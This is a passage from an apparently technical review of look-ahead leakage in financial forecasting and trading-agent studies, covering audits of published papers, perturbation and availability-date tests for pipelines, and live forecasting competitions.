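A model trained only on data from before the forecast avoids the leak, provided that the training data are dated correctly. The main drawback is lower quality. Yan and colleagues used about 2,000 GPU hours to train each of their twelve models, which are tiny compared with current commercial models.

Limiting a model's training data by date may affect performance less than one would expect. Kelly and colleagues report that portfolios based on their dated models performed close to those based on counterparts trained without a time limit. Comparisons between different kinds of model can mislead, though. In *The Information Content of News Embeddings* (2026), a news strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.38 with a model whose training data ended in 1999, compared with 1.79 with RoBERTa and 3.62 with Llama-2, both trained on much later text. The gap combines look-ahead with ordinary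 differences in the models' ability to interpret text, and ability could account for most of it.

Holding the model's size and training method fixed avoids this confusion. Chen and colleagues did this for numerical models, and *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) uses a similar design for language models. Dated models therefore suit long backtests and are the best available tool for measuring look-ahead.

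### Testing only after the cutoff

Anyone can test a model on data from after its cutoff, even if its developer keeps the weights secret. Meyer and colleagues recommend that a test comparing several models start after the latest cutoff among them. Otherwise the newest model would have an unfair advantage.

A model's exact knowledge cutoff may be uncertain. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes an audit of six models from 2026 whose knowledge ended three to six months before the date their developers stated. Relying on the stated date is safe in such cases but excludes some usable data. *FinCutBench* (2026) provides monthly financial questions for locating the cutoff more exactly.

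The main limitation of testing a model only on data from after its training cutoff is the short test period, and live forecasting has the same limitation. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), one of the models has a stated cutoff of February 2026, so only part of that year was clean for it. An annualized Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard error of about 1.4. Distinguishing a true ratio of 1 from zero at two standard errors takes four years of returns, and by then the model is obsolete. More assets and daily forecasts help to measure the rank IC, but they don't add market conditions that didn't occur in those six months.

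| Remedy | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Removing names and dates | Rating the tone of news with a current model | Remaining clues, and lost context |
| Correcting the output | Models that reveal their answer probabilities | May remove honest judgement too |
| Dated models | Long backtests with reliably dated training data | Cost, and usually lower ability |
| Testing after the cutoff | Any model, including closed ones | Short test periods |

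### Web searches that return later pages

An agent that searches the web can find the outcome even if its training data don't contain it. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) recorded search results for prediction-market questions while the questions were still open, then repeated the searches for 60 of them after the outcomes were known. They set three of the search services to return only pages published before the forecast date, but the results still nearly stated the outcome for 43% of the questions with Serper, 60% with Tavily and 92% with Exa. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a mean squared error of 0.080 with the filtered Exa results, against 0.224 with results Tavily had returned while the questions were open. Date filters can fail because many pages have no date and others keep their original date after an update, as when a match preview becomes a match report.

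## Audits of published forecasting studies

The experiments described so far measure how much a leak can change a score, but not how many published results contain one. To find that out, an auditor can check each paper's text for the safeguards the researchers described. With the code and data, the auditor can also remove a leak, rerun the test and measure the difference. The recent audits of trading research rely mostly on text, and they cover agents built on language models more than networks that read only prices.

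### A count across the sciences

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023) is the best-known earlier count of papers affected by leakage. They gathered reviews that had found leakage in other researchers' work and counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields, from medicine to political science. They sorted the causes into eight types, including temporal leakage, where the training data include events later than those in the test data.

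Kapoor and Narayanan also reran a group of studies on forecasting civil wars. Of the 12 papers with complete code and data, four contained leakage. Those four had reported that complex models beat logistic regression, an older and simpler method. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better.

The 294 papers cannot be used to estimate how common errors are, because the list includes only fields where somebody had already found them. The online version of the list later grew to 648 papers in 30 fields. In 2024 Kapoor, Narayanan and others published REFORMS, a checklist of 32 questions for scientists who use machine learning. Several counts specific to trading research followed in 2026.

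### Four audits of trading agents

*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveys 80 studies, selected from 246 candidates, that evaluate trades made by a language-model agent. The first version, in May, included 19. The survey records whether each study documents a time-consistent split, trading costs, the choice of assets and the timing of trades, and whether its code is public.

In *Beyond Agent Architecture*, Yao and Zheng (2026) narrowed 68 candidates to 30 studies published since 2023. One author coded the studies and the other checked every code. They distinguished full documentation from partial.

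Henry Zhang (2026), in *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, set the list of papers, the questions and five predictions before coding any papers. The 91 papers came from a curated collection, and 75 of them contained a trading test. Language models coded the papers and had to support each entry with a quotation, which a program then looked up in the paper. A second, blind coding of 18 papers agreed with the first on leakage in 89% of cases.

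The table shows how many studies documented each item.

| Item | Xia and colleagues, of 80 | Yao and Zheng, at least partly, of 30 | Yao and Zheng, fully, of 30 | Zhang, of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-consistent split | 50 | 25 | 12 | – |
| Separate test period | – | 21 | 13 | – |
| Trading costs | 47 | 14 | 0 | 37 |
| Timing of trades | 47 | 26 | 7 | – |
| Choice of assets | 48 | – | – | – |
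| Public code or other materials | 35 | 18 | 7 | 22 |

Public code is rarely enough for someone else to repeat the test. Of the 35 studies with code in the survey by Xia and colleagues, 33 lacked essential parts and the other two would run but had gaps.

The table has no row for point-in-time data because none of these audits counted it separately. Yao and Zheng gave full marks for either dated training and test periods or a clear point-in-time protocol. A study with a dated split could therefore get full marks even if its economic data included revisions that statistics offices made years later.

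The fourth audit, *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), graded 18 hand-picked papers on six threats to validity. The timing question applied to 14 of them, and each described only part of the sequence from available data to executed trade.

### Missing information is not a leak

Audits of published studies count what researchers reported, which may differ from what they did. A researcher may split the data properly but omit the dates, or describe a correct split and then compute features from the full sample. The counts also depend heavily on who reads the studies and how. Xia and colleagues found a documented time split in 2 of the 19 studies from their first search and 48 of the 61 from their second. For trading costs, the figures were 1 of 19 and 46 of 61. They warn against reading the difference as progress, because they had checked the coding of the first group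 more thoroughly and the second search used only one preprint archive. The combined figure for time splits, 50 of 80, therefore averages two very different measurements.

Auditors also disagree about the same paper. Yao and Zheng found no treatment of costs in CryptoTrade, an agent that trades cryptocurrencies, while Xu and colleagues found that it charges a proportional fee. Xu and colleagues credit four studies with adequate results from several market periods in the text of their audit, but six in its table. Zhang notes that Yao and Zheng withhold the counts from a later version of their audit until they have validated them, so the figures in the table are provisional.

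Zhang coded 75 papers for whether the language model's training cutoff came before the test period. It did in 24 papers and did not in 22, and the other 29 gave too little information to tell. The test period therefore overlaps the training data in between 22 (29%) and 51 (68%) of the papers. In 50 of the 51 papers with a confirmed or possible overlap, the researchers did not test after the cutoff, trade live or use a dated model. Zhang did not look up cutoffs that the papers omitted, so the developers' published dates could narrow the range. Even when an overlap is confirmed, the size and direction of its effect are unknown, since later training data improved the news portfolios described earlier but harmed many of the numerical forecasts.

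Zhang predicted that fewer than 10% of papers would report how many strategies the researchers had tried, but 40% reported either a number or a result corrected for the search. However, 13 of the 23 numbers only counted runs of the same strategy with different random seeds. Such runs measure how much the result varies by chance, not how many alternatives the researchers discarded.

None of these samples was random. Zhang says the shares describe only the collection they came from, and Xu and colleagues say their sample cannot be used to estimate rates for the field. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* cites a larger review of 164 papers on language models in finance, in which no single bias was discussed in more than 28% of the papers. That figure does not show how often the biases occur, because a paper that discusses look-ahead bias may still contain it.

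### Leaks that a reader can establish

Reading a paper can still reveal a definite leak if it describes a rule that needs later information. Xu and colleagues found two such cases. FinCon, a system of several cooperating agents, draws its portfolios from shares with more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods combined. An investor at the start of the test could not have known which companies would later attract that much news. FinMem's developers chose the risk setting for their agent, which has a layered memory, by comparing returns in the test period.

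It is less clear whether CryptoTrade's backtests contain look-ahead leakage. Its developers justify their choice of currencies with market values from June 2024, although some of the tests cover 2023. They may have picked the currencies earlier and added the justification afterwards.

Proving that a backtest has a leak does not show how much the leak inflated the results. For example, nobody knows what FinCon would have earned with a list of shares drawn up in advance. Zhang compared papers to learn something about the size of this effect, but only 13 stated a usable Sharpe ratio in the abstract or conclusion. The median was 1.62 in the 11 papers that deducted costs and 3.46 in the two that did not, a difference that could easily be chance.

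Rerunning a study can measure how much an assumption affects its results, though usually only one assumption at a time. Xu and colleagues cite a reproduction of TradingAgents, another multi-agent system, on five shares over one year. The system's Sharpe ratio was 0.43 before trading costs and 0.22 after. The reproduction measured the effect of costs, but not how much the language model remembered of that year.

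### Claims of 80% to 95% accuracy

High accuracy is often the first reason to suspect leakage in price forecasting. Gui (2024), in *Machine learning in weekly movement prediction*, reviewed highly cited studies that predict whether a share or index will rise or fall. Several report accuracies of 80% to more than 90%. Gui suspects that some of the researchers shuffled their data before splitting it. Gui did not rerun the studies and writes only that they "may suffer" from look-ahead.

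For comparison, the CatBoost model that Rahimikia and colleagues tested on US shares got the direction right about 51% of the time. The gap is larger than it looks. If daily returns and forecasts follow a normal distribution with an average of zero, and ρ is the correlation between them, then

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

An investor who buys an index when the forecast is positive and bets against it when the forecast is negative would then have these Sharpe ratios before costs:

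| Accuracy on daily returns | Correlation ρ | Annual Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.03 | 0.4 |
| 55% | 0.16 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 13.4 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 18.5 |

The results in the last two rows are in the range of the backtests that used a day's closing data to buy shares at that day's opening price. A claim of 90% accuracy in predicting the next day's return is therefore a strong reason to look for a mistake.

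The mistake may not be look-ahead. Gui's own test covered eight kinds of model and nine indices and shares, with only 20 weeks for each index or share. Random guessing has a 0.6% chance of getting at least 16 of 20 weeks right. Across the 72 combinations of model and asset, the chance that at least one reaches 80% would be about 35% if the combinations were independent. They are related, so the true chance is lower, but a researcher who reports only the best result can reach 80% without any leak. The reported accuracy may also be for an easier target than the next return, such as the direction of prices over several months, which a model that always predicts "up" will often get right in a long rising market.

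### How repeating yesterday's price earns a high R²

Many researchers forecast the price itself and report the R² of that forecast:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_t (y_t-\hat y_t)^2}{\sum_t (y_t-\bar y)^2}$$

where y is the price, ŷ the forecast and ȳ the average price in the test period. Take the forecast that repeats yesterday's price. Its error is one day's price change, so over T days the numerator is about Tσ², where σ is the standard deviation of a daily change. The denominator depends on how far the price wanders from its average. For a random walk, the average squared distance is about σ²T/6, which gives

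$$R^2\approx 1-\frac{T\sigma^2}{T\cdot\sigma^2T/6}=1-\frac{6}{T}$$

Over a year of 250 trading days, a forecast that repeats the previous day's price typically has an R² of 0.976. Individual years vary, and R² is lower when the price stays close to where it started. If the researcher scores returns instead of prices, the same forecast predicts a return of zero every day and has an R² of about zero.

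*Forecasting stock prices with long-short term memory neural network* (2020) reports an R² above 0.94 for an LSTM with attention on both the S&P 500 and the Dow Jones Industrial Average. Repeating yesterday's price can score that high over a year, so the figure is not evidence of skill or leakage. Even halving the error of the repeated price, which would be an extraordinary success, would raise R² only from 0.976 to 0.994.

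### A wavelet model from 2017

The much-discussed *A deep learning framework for financial time series using stacked autoencoders* (Bao, Yue and Rao, 2017) forecasts the next day's closing level of six share indices, using data from July 2008 to September 2016. A wavelet transform first removes small fluctuations. Stacked autoencoders, networks that learn to compress their inputs, then condense 18 to 25 daily variables into ten, and an LSTM makes the forecast. Bao and colleagues found the combination more accurate and more profitable than three simpler networks.

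*Forecasting Market Indices Using Stacked Autoencoders & LSTM* (Kinlay, 2022) summarises the claim of Bao and colleagues as 90% to 95% accuracy one day ahead. But Bao and colleagues measured the percentage error, the correlation with the actual price and a related error coefficient, none of which measures how often a forecast gets the direction right. The 90% to 95% figure probably refers to the correlations, which were between 0.93 and 0.95 for five of the six indices.

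In 2018, Tsang, Deng and Xie built a modified version using the same dataset in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Financial Time-Series Modelling*. The table compares their results for the S&P 500 with those of Bao and colleagues. The last row is calculated for the repeated price, assuming the index's daily changes had a standard deviation of 1%, close to the actual value in those years.

| Forecast | Average percentage error | Correlation with actual price |
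|---|---|---|
| LSTM alone, Bao and colleagues | 1.7% | 0.875 |
| Wavelets, autoencoders and LSTM, Bao and colleagues | 1.1% | 0.946 |
| Modified version, Tsang and colleagues | 0.4% | 0.999 |
| Repeating yesterday's price | about 0.8% | about 0.98 over a year |

Bao and colleagues' model appears to have predicted prices less accurately than repeating yesterday's price would have. Its scores look impressive only next to those of weaker networks, and a model could reach them without look-ahead. Tsang and colleagues attribute its errors to detail lost in denoising, poor starting weights and too little training.

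Readers suspect a leak because of the wavelet step. The transform averages neighbouring days in blocks of two and then four, so the cleaned price of a block's first day can depend on the prices of the next three days. This is harmless only if Bao and colleagues transformed each window separately, using data up to the forecast origin. They might have transformed the whole series once, or the training and test periods as two blocks. Their description of the step does not specify which of the three they did.

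The scores also can't show whether future data leaked into the inputs. Adding the wavelets and autoencoders cut the error from 1.7% to 1.1%, but smoother inputs could have done that by making training easier. A poor score doesn't rule out a leak, because a badly trained network may fail to use the leaked information.

The results of Tsang and colleagues are more suspicious. Half the error of repeating the previous price would mean that the model explained about three quarters of the variation in daily returns and predicted their direction correctly about 83% of the time. They did take some precautions, training on two years of data, choosing the model on the next three months and testing on the three months after that. They also scaled each part with the minimum and maximum of its training data. But they don't specify which stretch of prices each wavelet transform covered. Look-ahead in the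 denoised inputs would explain such a result, although only their code could confirm it.

Luis Miguens Cardoso built models from the same components, stacked autoencoders and an LSTM, for a master's thesis. The models either failed on new data or ended up close to a naive forecast. This makes the earlier researchers' very low errors harder to believe, but a different implementation can't show what they did.

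*Enhancing Deep Learning Forecasts with Wavelet Decomposition* (2026), a study of the Ghana Stock Exchange, is also ambiguous about leakage. It lists its steps in order: compute returns, scale them, apply a wavelet transform, then cut the seven-day windows. Followed literally, this order lets later returns affect earlier inputs. But the list may simplify what the program does, and it would also fit a program that repeats all the steps for each forecast using only past data.

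Researchers can re-examine the 2017 model with the dataset that Bao and colleagues released, which, according to Tsang and colleagues, contains prices, technical indicators, exchange rates and interest rates. They could run the wavelet step in each of the three ways and measure how much the error changes. That would show how much a leak could have contributed, but not which version Bao and colleagues used.

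## Testing a pipeline for leakage, and forecasting in real time

A researcher who has a study's code and raw data can test for leaks directly instead of guessing at them from the text. Fonseca's criterion, that changing later data must never change an earlier forecast, can be run as an automated test.

### The perturbation test

The test needs the raw data, an availability date for every value, and the complete program that turns the data into forecasts. For a forecast origin t, the researcher does the following:

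1. Run the program and save every forecast with an origin at or before t.
2. Copy the raw data and replace every value that became available after t with a random number.
3. Run the whole program on the copy with the same random seed, including the scaling, the choice of features and the training.
4. Compare the two sets of forecasts. Any difference up to t means that later data influenced them.
5. Repeat with other values of t.

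If D and D′ are two versions of the data that agree on everything available by t, a clean program satisfies

$$\hat y_s(D)=\hat y_s(D')\qquad\text{for all } s\le t$$

The test can find a leak anywhere in the program. If the researcher forgot to purge the training set, the random prices change the last training labels, and therefore the weights and the forecast. If the scaling uses the full sample, the random prices change the mean. When Zhang and colleagues ran a version of this test, altering later data moved the normalised scores from shifted features by 3.06 for American shares and 2.41 for Chinese ones.

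Neural networks complicate step 4, because training on graphics processors can produce slightly different weights even with the same seed. Running the unchanged program twice shows how large these differences are. Skipping the training and comparing what goes into it takes less computation. If the scaled inputs, labels and settings are identical in both runs, the later data could not have affected the weights.

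The researcher has to change the raw data because a leak may occur before the model receives its inputs. In the earlier example of a three-day centred average, prices of 100, 100, 100 and 105 give a value of 101.67 on day 3. If the researcher changes only the feature rows after day 3, the causal mask blocks those rows, the forecast stays the same and the program passes. If the researcher instead changes the raw price of day 4 to 90, the feature on day 3 falls to 96.67, which exposes the leak. Changing later rows of a network's input is a good check of the mask, but it can't detect leaks introduced when the rows were prepared.

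### What a pass leaves open

A leakage test can miss a leak that falls between the dates it checks. This happens easily with news, because many backtests join headlines to prices by calendar date, which puts a 16:05 headline in the same row as the 16:00 closing price. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Jackson Wang tested a rule that buys a share after good company news and bets against it after bad news. With headlines joined by date and trades from close to close, the rule earned 0.32% per trade in 2026. With headlines joined by publication time and trades from the next opening, it lost 0.067% per trade. The 178 headlines published after the close caused most of the difference.

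Wang's benchmark for trading agents includes a perturbation test. It replays an agent's recorded replies on three copies of the market, with random prices and headlines after a cut day, and checks that every prompt up to the cut stays identical. Because the test compares prompts, the language model doesn't have to be called again. The agents trade only after every fifth close, though, so a leak that lasts one evening shows up only if the cut falls on a trading decision. With cuts on decision days, the test caught all 48 leaks that Wang planted. With cuts at fixed points in the period, it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 data. Three cut days chosen at random would all miss the decision days about half the time, since (4/5)³ is 0.51.

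More generally, if a leak affects a share q of all dates, the chance that n randomly chosen dates all miss it is

$$(1-q)^n$$

If Apple's June-quarter earnings were recorded under the last day of the quarter instead of the publication date, the error would affect 33 of about 91 days. A test on ten random dates would miss it only 1% of the time. For a leak that affects one date in a hundred, the test needs about 300 dates to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%.

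The replacement values matter too. If a feature contains the return from day t + 1 to day t + 2, raising all prices after day t by 10% leaves that return unchanged, so the test misses the leak. Replacing those prices with independent random values avoids this problem. The test can also miss a leak if a feature records only whether tomorrow's price is higher than today's. If today's price is 100, changing tomorrow's from 105 to 103 has no effect on the feature, but changing it to 95 does. It is therefore better to try several different replacements and to compare the model's exact scores rather than its decisions to buy or sell.

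The test cannot detect leakage caused by a wrong availability date. If the database wrongly lists Apple's earnings as public on 27 June, step 2 leaves them unchanged in a test for 10 July. The test also misses later events that are already built into earlier values, as when a vendor adjusts past prices for later share splits.

The perturbation test also doesn't detect what a pretrained model learned from later data, because the weights are the same in both runs. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, and it got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For periods after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, which was not clearly different from zero. Every prompt could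 pass the perturbation test even though the model retained information about 2022. Extending the test to the weights would require retraining the model on altered data.

### Comparing a batch run with a streaming run

A backtest usually processes the whole history at once. A live program receives the data one day at a time and can't use a row that does not exist yet. A researcher can therefore look for leaks by running the same program both ways and comparing the results. Saggese and Smith (2025) built this comparison into *DataFlow*, a software framework for machine learning on time series.

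Each step of a program has a context window, the number of past rows it needs. A three-day moving average needs three. The researcher first runs the program on the full history and saves the results. The researcher then cuts the history into stretches of various lengths, each at least as long as the context window, and runs the program on each stretch with enough earlier data attached. Both runs should give the same results, apart from rounding.

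Saggese and Smith's example of the kind of bug they want to catch is a single wrong sign. In the Python library pandas, `shift(1)` gives yesterday's price and `shift(-1)` gives tomorrow's. In the batch run, `shift(-1)` fills the row for day t with the price of day t + 1. In a stretch that ends on day t, that price is missing, so the row stays empty and the two runs differ. They differ only at the end of a stretch, so the boundaries have to vary.

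A mismatch doesn't always mean a leak. The program may contain randomness, or the programmer may have stated too short a context window. An average over the entire history, for example, depends on where the stretch of data begins. A method that uses later data can be made safe by assigning its result to a later date. A five-day average centred on day t uses data through day t + 2, so it is safe in the row for that day.

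The comparison needs no invented prices, but it misses errors in the data themselves. If the table lists Apple's June-quarter earnings in the row for 27 June, both the full history and a stretch ending on 10 July contain them, so the results match even though the figure was not public until 30 July. A revised economic statistic stored under its original month goes undetected for the same reason. The perturbation test would catch the earnings error if the researcher had the true publication date, because it selects values by when they became available. Saggese and Smith's framework tracks when data arrive, which prevents the error if that time is recorded correctly.

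### A checker that follows availability dates

Both methods test a program on particular data and dates. Fonseca wanted a guarantee for all data and all dates, and modelled it on non-interference, a property from computer security. A program has this property if its secret inputs cannot influence its public outputs. In a backtest, the data from after t correspond to the secret inputs, and the forecast at t corresponds to the public output.

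Fonseca's checker does not run the pipeline. It goes through the steps and works out, for each result, the latest availability date of anything that went into it. If a(x) stands for that date, then any calculation f on several inputs has

$$a\big(f(x_1,\dots,x_n)\big)=\max_i\,a(x_i)$$

The checker accepts a forecast only if its date is no later than t. If a forecast for 10 July combines that day's share price with earnings published on 30 July, the result has the date 30 July and the checker rejects it. Relabelling the earnings as a figure from 27 June doesn't change this, because the checker keeps the date of the underlying data. If a step looks up the latest version of a statistic as of 10 July, the result has the date 10 July, even if the archive also holds later versions.

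Fonseca proves that every pipeline the checker accepts is free of look-ahead, provided the dates supplied with the data are right. For pipelines of 10 to 100,000 steps, checking time grew almost in proportion to length.

No software can guarantee a correct answer about leakage for every pipeline. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a pipeline runs one more step of some program P each day. While P is running, the pipeline treats tomorrow's price as unavailable. Once P stops, the pipeline marks tomorrow's price as available today and uses it in the forecast. This pipeline leaks if and only if P eventually stops, so a checker that gave the right answer for every pipeline would also solve Turing's problem. A search through dates and data will eventually find a leak if there is one, but no method can always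 confirm that there is none.

The difficulty arises because the pipeline computes an availability date from data values. Fonseca therefore limits the checker to pipelines that take their dates from a source or a fixed rule. This excludes some harmless programs, such as one that uses a company's market value to choose between the SEC's 40-day and 45-day deadlines. The checker would accept a uniform 45-day lag.

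To compare the methods, Fonseca wrote 33 pipelines with leaks and 20 without. The "two-run test" in the table is a perturbation test at sampled dates. The window comparison is Fonseca's own check for consistency between shifted stretches of data. It resembles Saggese and Smith's method but does not use their software.

| Method | Leaks missed, of 33 | Clean pipelines rejected, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
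| Two-run test | 18 | 0 |
| Window comparison | 33 | 0 |
| Availability checker | 0 | 15 |

Some leaks occurred only between the dates that the two-run test sampled. Others passed through a threshold that the test's changes did not cross, or came from later values relabelled with earlier dates. The 15 wrong rejections happened because the checker treats every calculation as a black box. For example, if a step subtracts tomorrow's price from itself, the result is always zero and contains no information, but the checker still gives it tomorrow's date.

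Fonseca also tried nine pipelines on proprietary market data. The checker accepted the four clean ones and rejected the five with leaks, which included restated company accounts and a list of surviving companies. The two-run test found four of the five. It missed an error in the timing of a weekly release because the delay was short and the error didn't change the selected row on any of the sampled dates.

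Fonseca designed the 33 leaks to defeat the other methods, so the perturbation test's miss rate of 18 in 33 does not estimate how often it would miss leaks in ordinary code. The 15 wrong rejections are equally artificial, since programmers rarely subtract a price from itself. A more practical weakness is that the checker works only on pipelines written in Fonseca's small language. A researcher with a backtest in Python has to rewrite it first, and the rewritten version may leave out the mistake that causes the leak.

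The checker doesn't examine a model's weights either. Fonseca suggests that future work could include the training cutoff among the dates. Researchers can already do this by hand if they treat a file of weights as data that became available at the cutoff τ and reject every forecast from before τ.

### Forecasts made before the outcome exists

If a forecast is recorded before the outcome exists, the outcome can't have leaked into it through the code, the database or the weights. The M6 competition tested financial forecasts this way. *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) describes twelve four-week rounds, beginning in March 2022. Teams had to submit a portfolio and forecasts for 50 American shares and 50 exchange-traded funds by 18:00 GMT on the Sunday before each round.

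For each asset, a team gave the probabilities that its return would rank in the lowest fifth of the 100, the next fifth, and so on. The organisers scored these with the ranked probability score, where lower is better:

$$\mathrm{RPS}=\frac15\sum_{j=1}^{5}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{j}(q_k-f_k)\right)^2$$

Here f is the forecast probability of each fifth, and q is 1 for the fifth the asset landed in and 0 for the others. The benchmark gave every fifth a probability of 20%, which scores 0.24 for an asset that lands in the top or bottom fifth, 0.08 for one in the middle, and 0.16 on average.

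Of the 163 teams that competed from the start, 38 forecast better than this benchmark and 47 built a better portfolio than a simple benchmark portfolio. Eleven did both, about the number expected if success in the two tasks were unrelated (163 × 38/163 × 47/163 is 10.96). None of the eleven improved on the benchmark's forecast score by more than 2.2%, or about 0.0035 points. Makridakis and colleagues caution that a year is too short to separate skill from luck.

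The competition also shows how hard it is to keep a live test going. Only 26 of the 163 teams submitted something new in all twelve rounds, and 39 submitted only once.

Because language models can remember the periods they are tested on, researchers have since developed several more live tests. *Time Travel is Cheating* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeepFund, a live fund benchmark. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) had 21 language models trade on live prices and news for 50 days. According to Bencsik and colleagues, it found that high scores on general benchmarks did not predict trading success. *PortBench* (2026) adds a real-time mode to its historical tests and reports results for six models over 12 trading days in July 2026.

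Live benchmarks for numerical sequence models mostly test forecasts of things other than returns. *TS-Arena* (2025) accepts forecasts only before the true values exist and reports on a year of energy data. Impermanent tests forecasts of activity on GitHub. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) describes a benchmark that never scores a new model on periods whose outcomes were already public when the model joined.

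Testing a model on data from after its release is weaker than a live test, because the outcomes are already available to whoever makes the forecasts. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026), a study of the carbon intensity of Nordic electricity, uses such data for its main test. A separate log records each 96-hour forecast a few hours after its origin, when most of those hours are still in the future.

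In a sealed test, the outcomes already exist but the organiser withholds them. Most of the earlier M competitions worked like this. A sealed test is quicker than waiting for new outcomes, but anyone can look up past share prices, so the organiser has to hide what the series are, as Bencsik and colleagues did in their private rounds. They also left a file of fake answers where an agent searching the computer would find it, and no agent's forecasts matched the fake answers better than chance. They did not test whether a model could recognise the period from the features. A sealed test also becomes less reliable with repeated use, because every score the organiser returns reveals a little about the hidden outcomes.

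Trading strategies usually perform worse live than in backtests. In 2017, Antti Suhonen, Matthias Lennkh and Fabrice Perez compared the backtests of 215 strategies sold by investment banks with their later live results, and found a median fall of 73% in the Sharpe ratio. Thomas Wiecki and colleagues studied 888 strategies that users had written on the trading platform Quantopian. The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in the Sharpe ratio on later data. Neither study isolates the effect of look-ahead leakage, because later results can also be worse when developers choose the strategies with the best backtests, some of which were lucky, and when markets change.

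### How long a live test takes

Let a strategy's annual excess return have an average of μ and a standard deviation of σ, so that its true Sharpe ratio is S = μ/σ. After a number of years T, the measured average return has a standard error of σ/√T if returns are independent over time. The t-statistic, which is the average divided by its standard error, is therefore about

$$t\approx\frac{\mu}{\sigma/\sqrt{T}}=S\sqrt{T}\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad T\approx\left(\frac{t}{S}\right)^2$$

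Researchers commonly ask for a t-statistic of at least 2. The formula gives the time needed for the expected t-statistic to reach 2, but half of all strategies with that true ratio would still fall short at that point. Reaching an 80% chance of passing takes about twice as long.

| True Sharpe ratio | Years until t averages 2 | Years for an 80% chance of t ≥ 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 32 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 |
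| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

M6 lasted about a year, so only strategies with a true ratio of 2 or more could expect to reach the threshold. The required ratio rises to 4.5 for the 50 days of *LiveTradeBench* and 9.2 for the 12 days of *PortBench*. Luck is also a problem in large competitions, since about four of 163 teams without any skill would exceed 2 by chance.

Across 26 runs of trading agents in Wang's data, each covering roughly a year, the 95% interval for the Sharpe ratio was typically 3.9 wide, which matches the formula's width for one year (2 × 1.96). One year can also be unrepresentative. In the practice year of Bencsik and colleagues, 96% of the agents' models had negative scores, although 98% had positive scores in all four later rounds.

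Forecasting more assets shortens the wait only if it adds independent bets. With an IC of 0.02, reaching the threshold takes about four years at 50 independent bets a week and less than five months at 500.

Disproving a strong claim is much faster. If a backtest shows a ratio of 3 because of a leak and the true ratio is 0.5, the live result would be two standard errors below the claim after (2/2.5)² years, or about eight months. For a claimed ratio of 20, this would take only days. Live results would take 16 years to expose a leak that adds only 0.5 to the ratio, whereas a perturbation test on the right date finds it in an afternoon.

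Backtests also make it easier to compare models. Suppose two strategies have equal volatility, their returns have a correlation of ρ, and their Sharpe ratios differ by Δ. For a test on the same days,

$$t\approx\frac{\Delta\sqrt{T}}{\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}$$

With Δ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.8, t reaches 2 after 6.4 years. If the models trade in different periods, ρ is zero and the comparison takes 32 years. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) notes that live systems evaluated at different times answer different questions, and a model released next year cannot trade this year's market live. In a backtest, both models can trade the same 20 years, including crashes that a short live test is unlikely to contain. Wang could run 91 replays in all of a crash, a long decline and a rise. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart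 on average, compared with 8.7 points between the best and worst models of 2026. The organiser of a live test can run several copies of an agent side by side to measure that variation, but all the copies trade in the same market.

A forecaster can also use live forecasts to check the backtest long before the profits are conclusive. The forecaster saves every forecast with the data the program had at the time, and a few months later runs the backtest over the same dates. Saggese and Smith describe such comparisons as reconciliation between research and production models. If the backtest's forecast for 10 July differs from the live one, the forecaster can look for the input that changed. Apple's earnings would appear in the backtest's data but not in the saved data, even if the database had the wrong publication date. A statistic that was revised later would also show up in the comparison.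 Three months of saved forecasts are enough to find errors of this kind.
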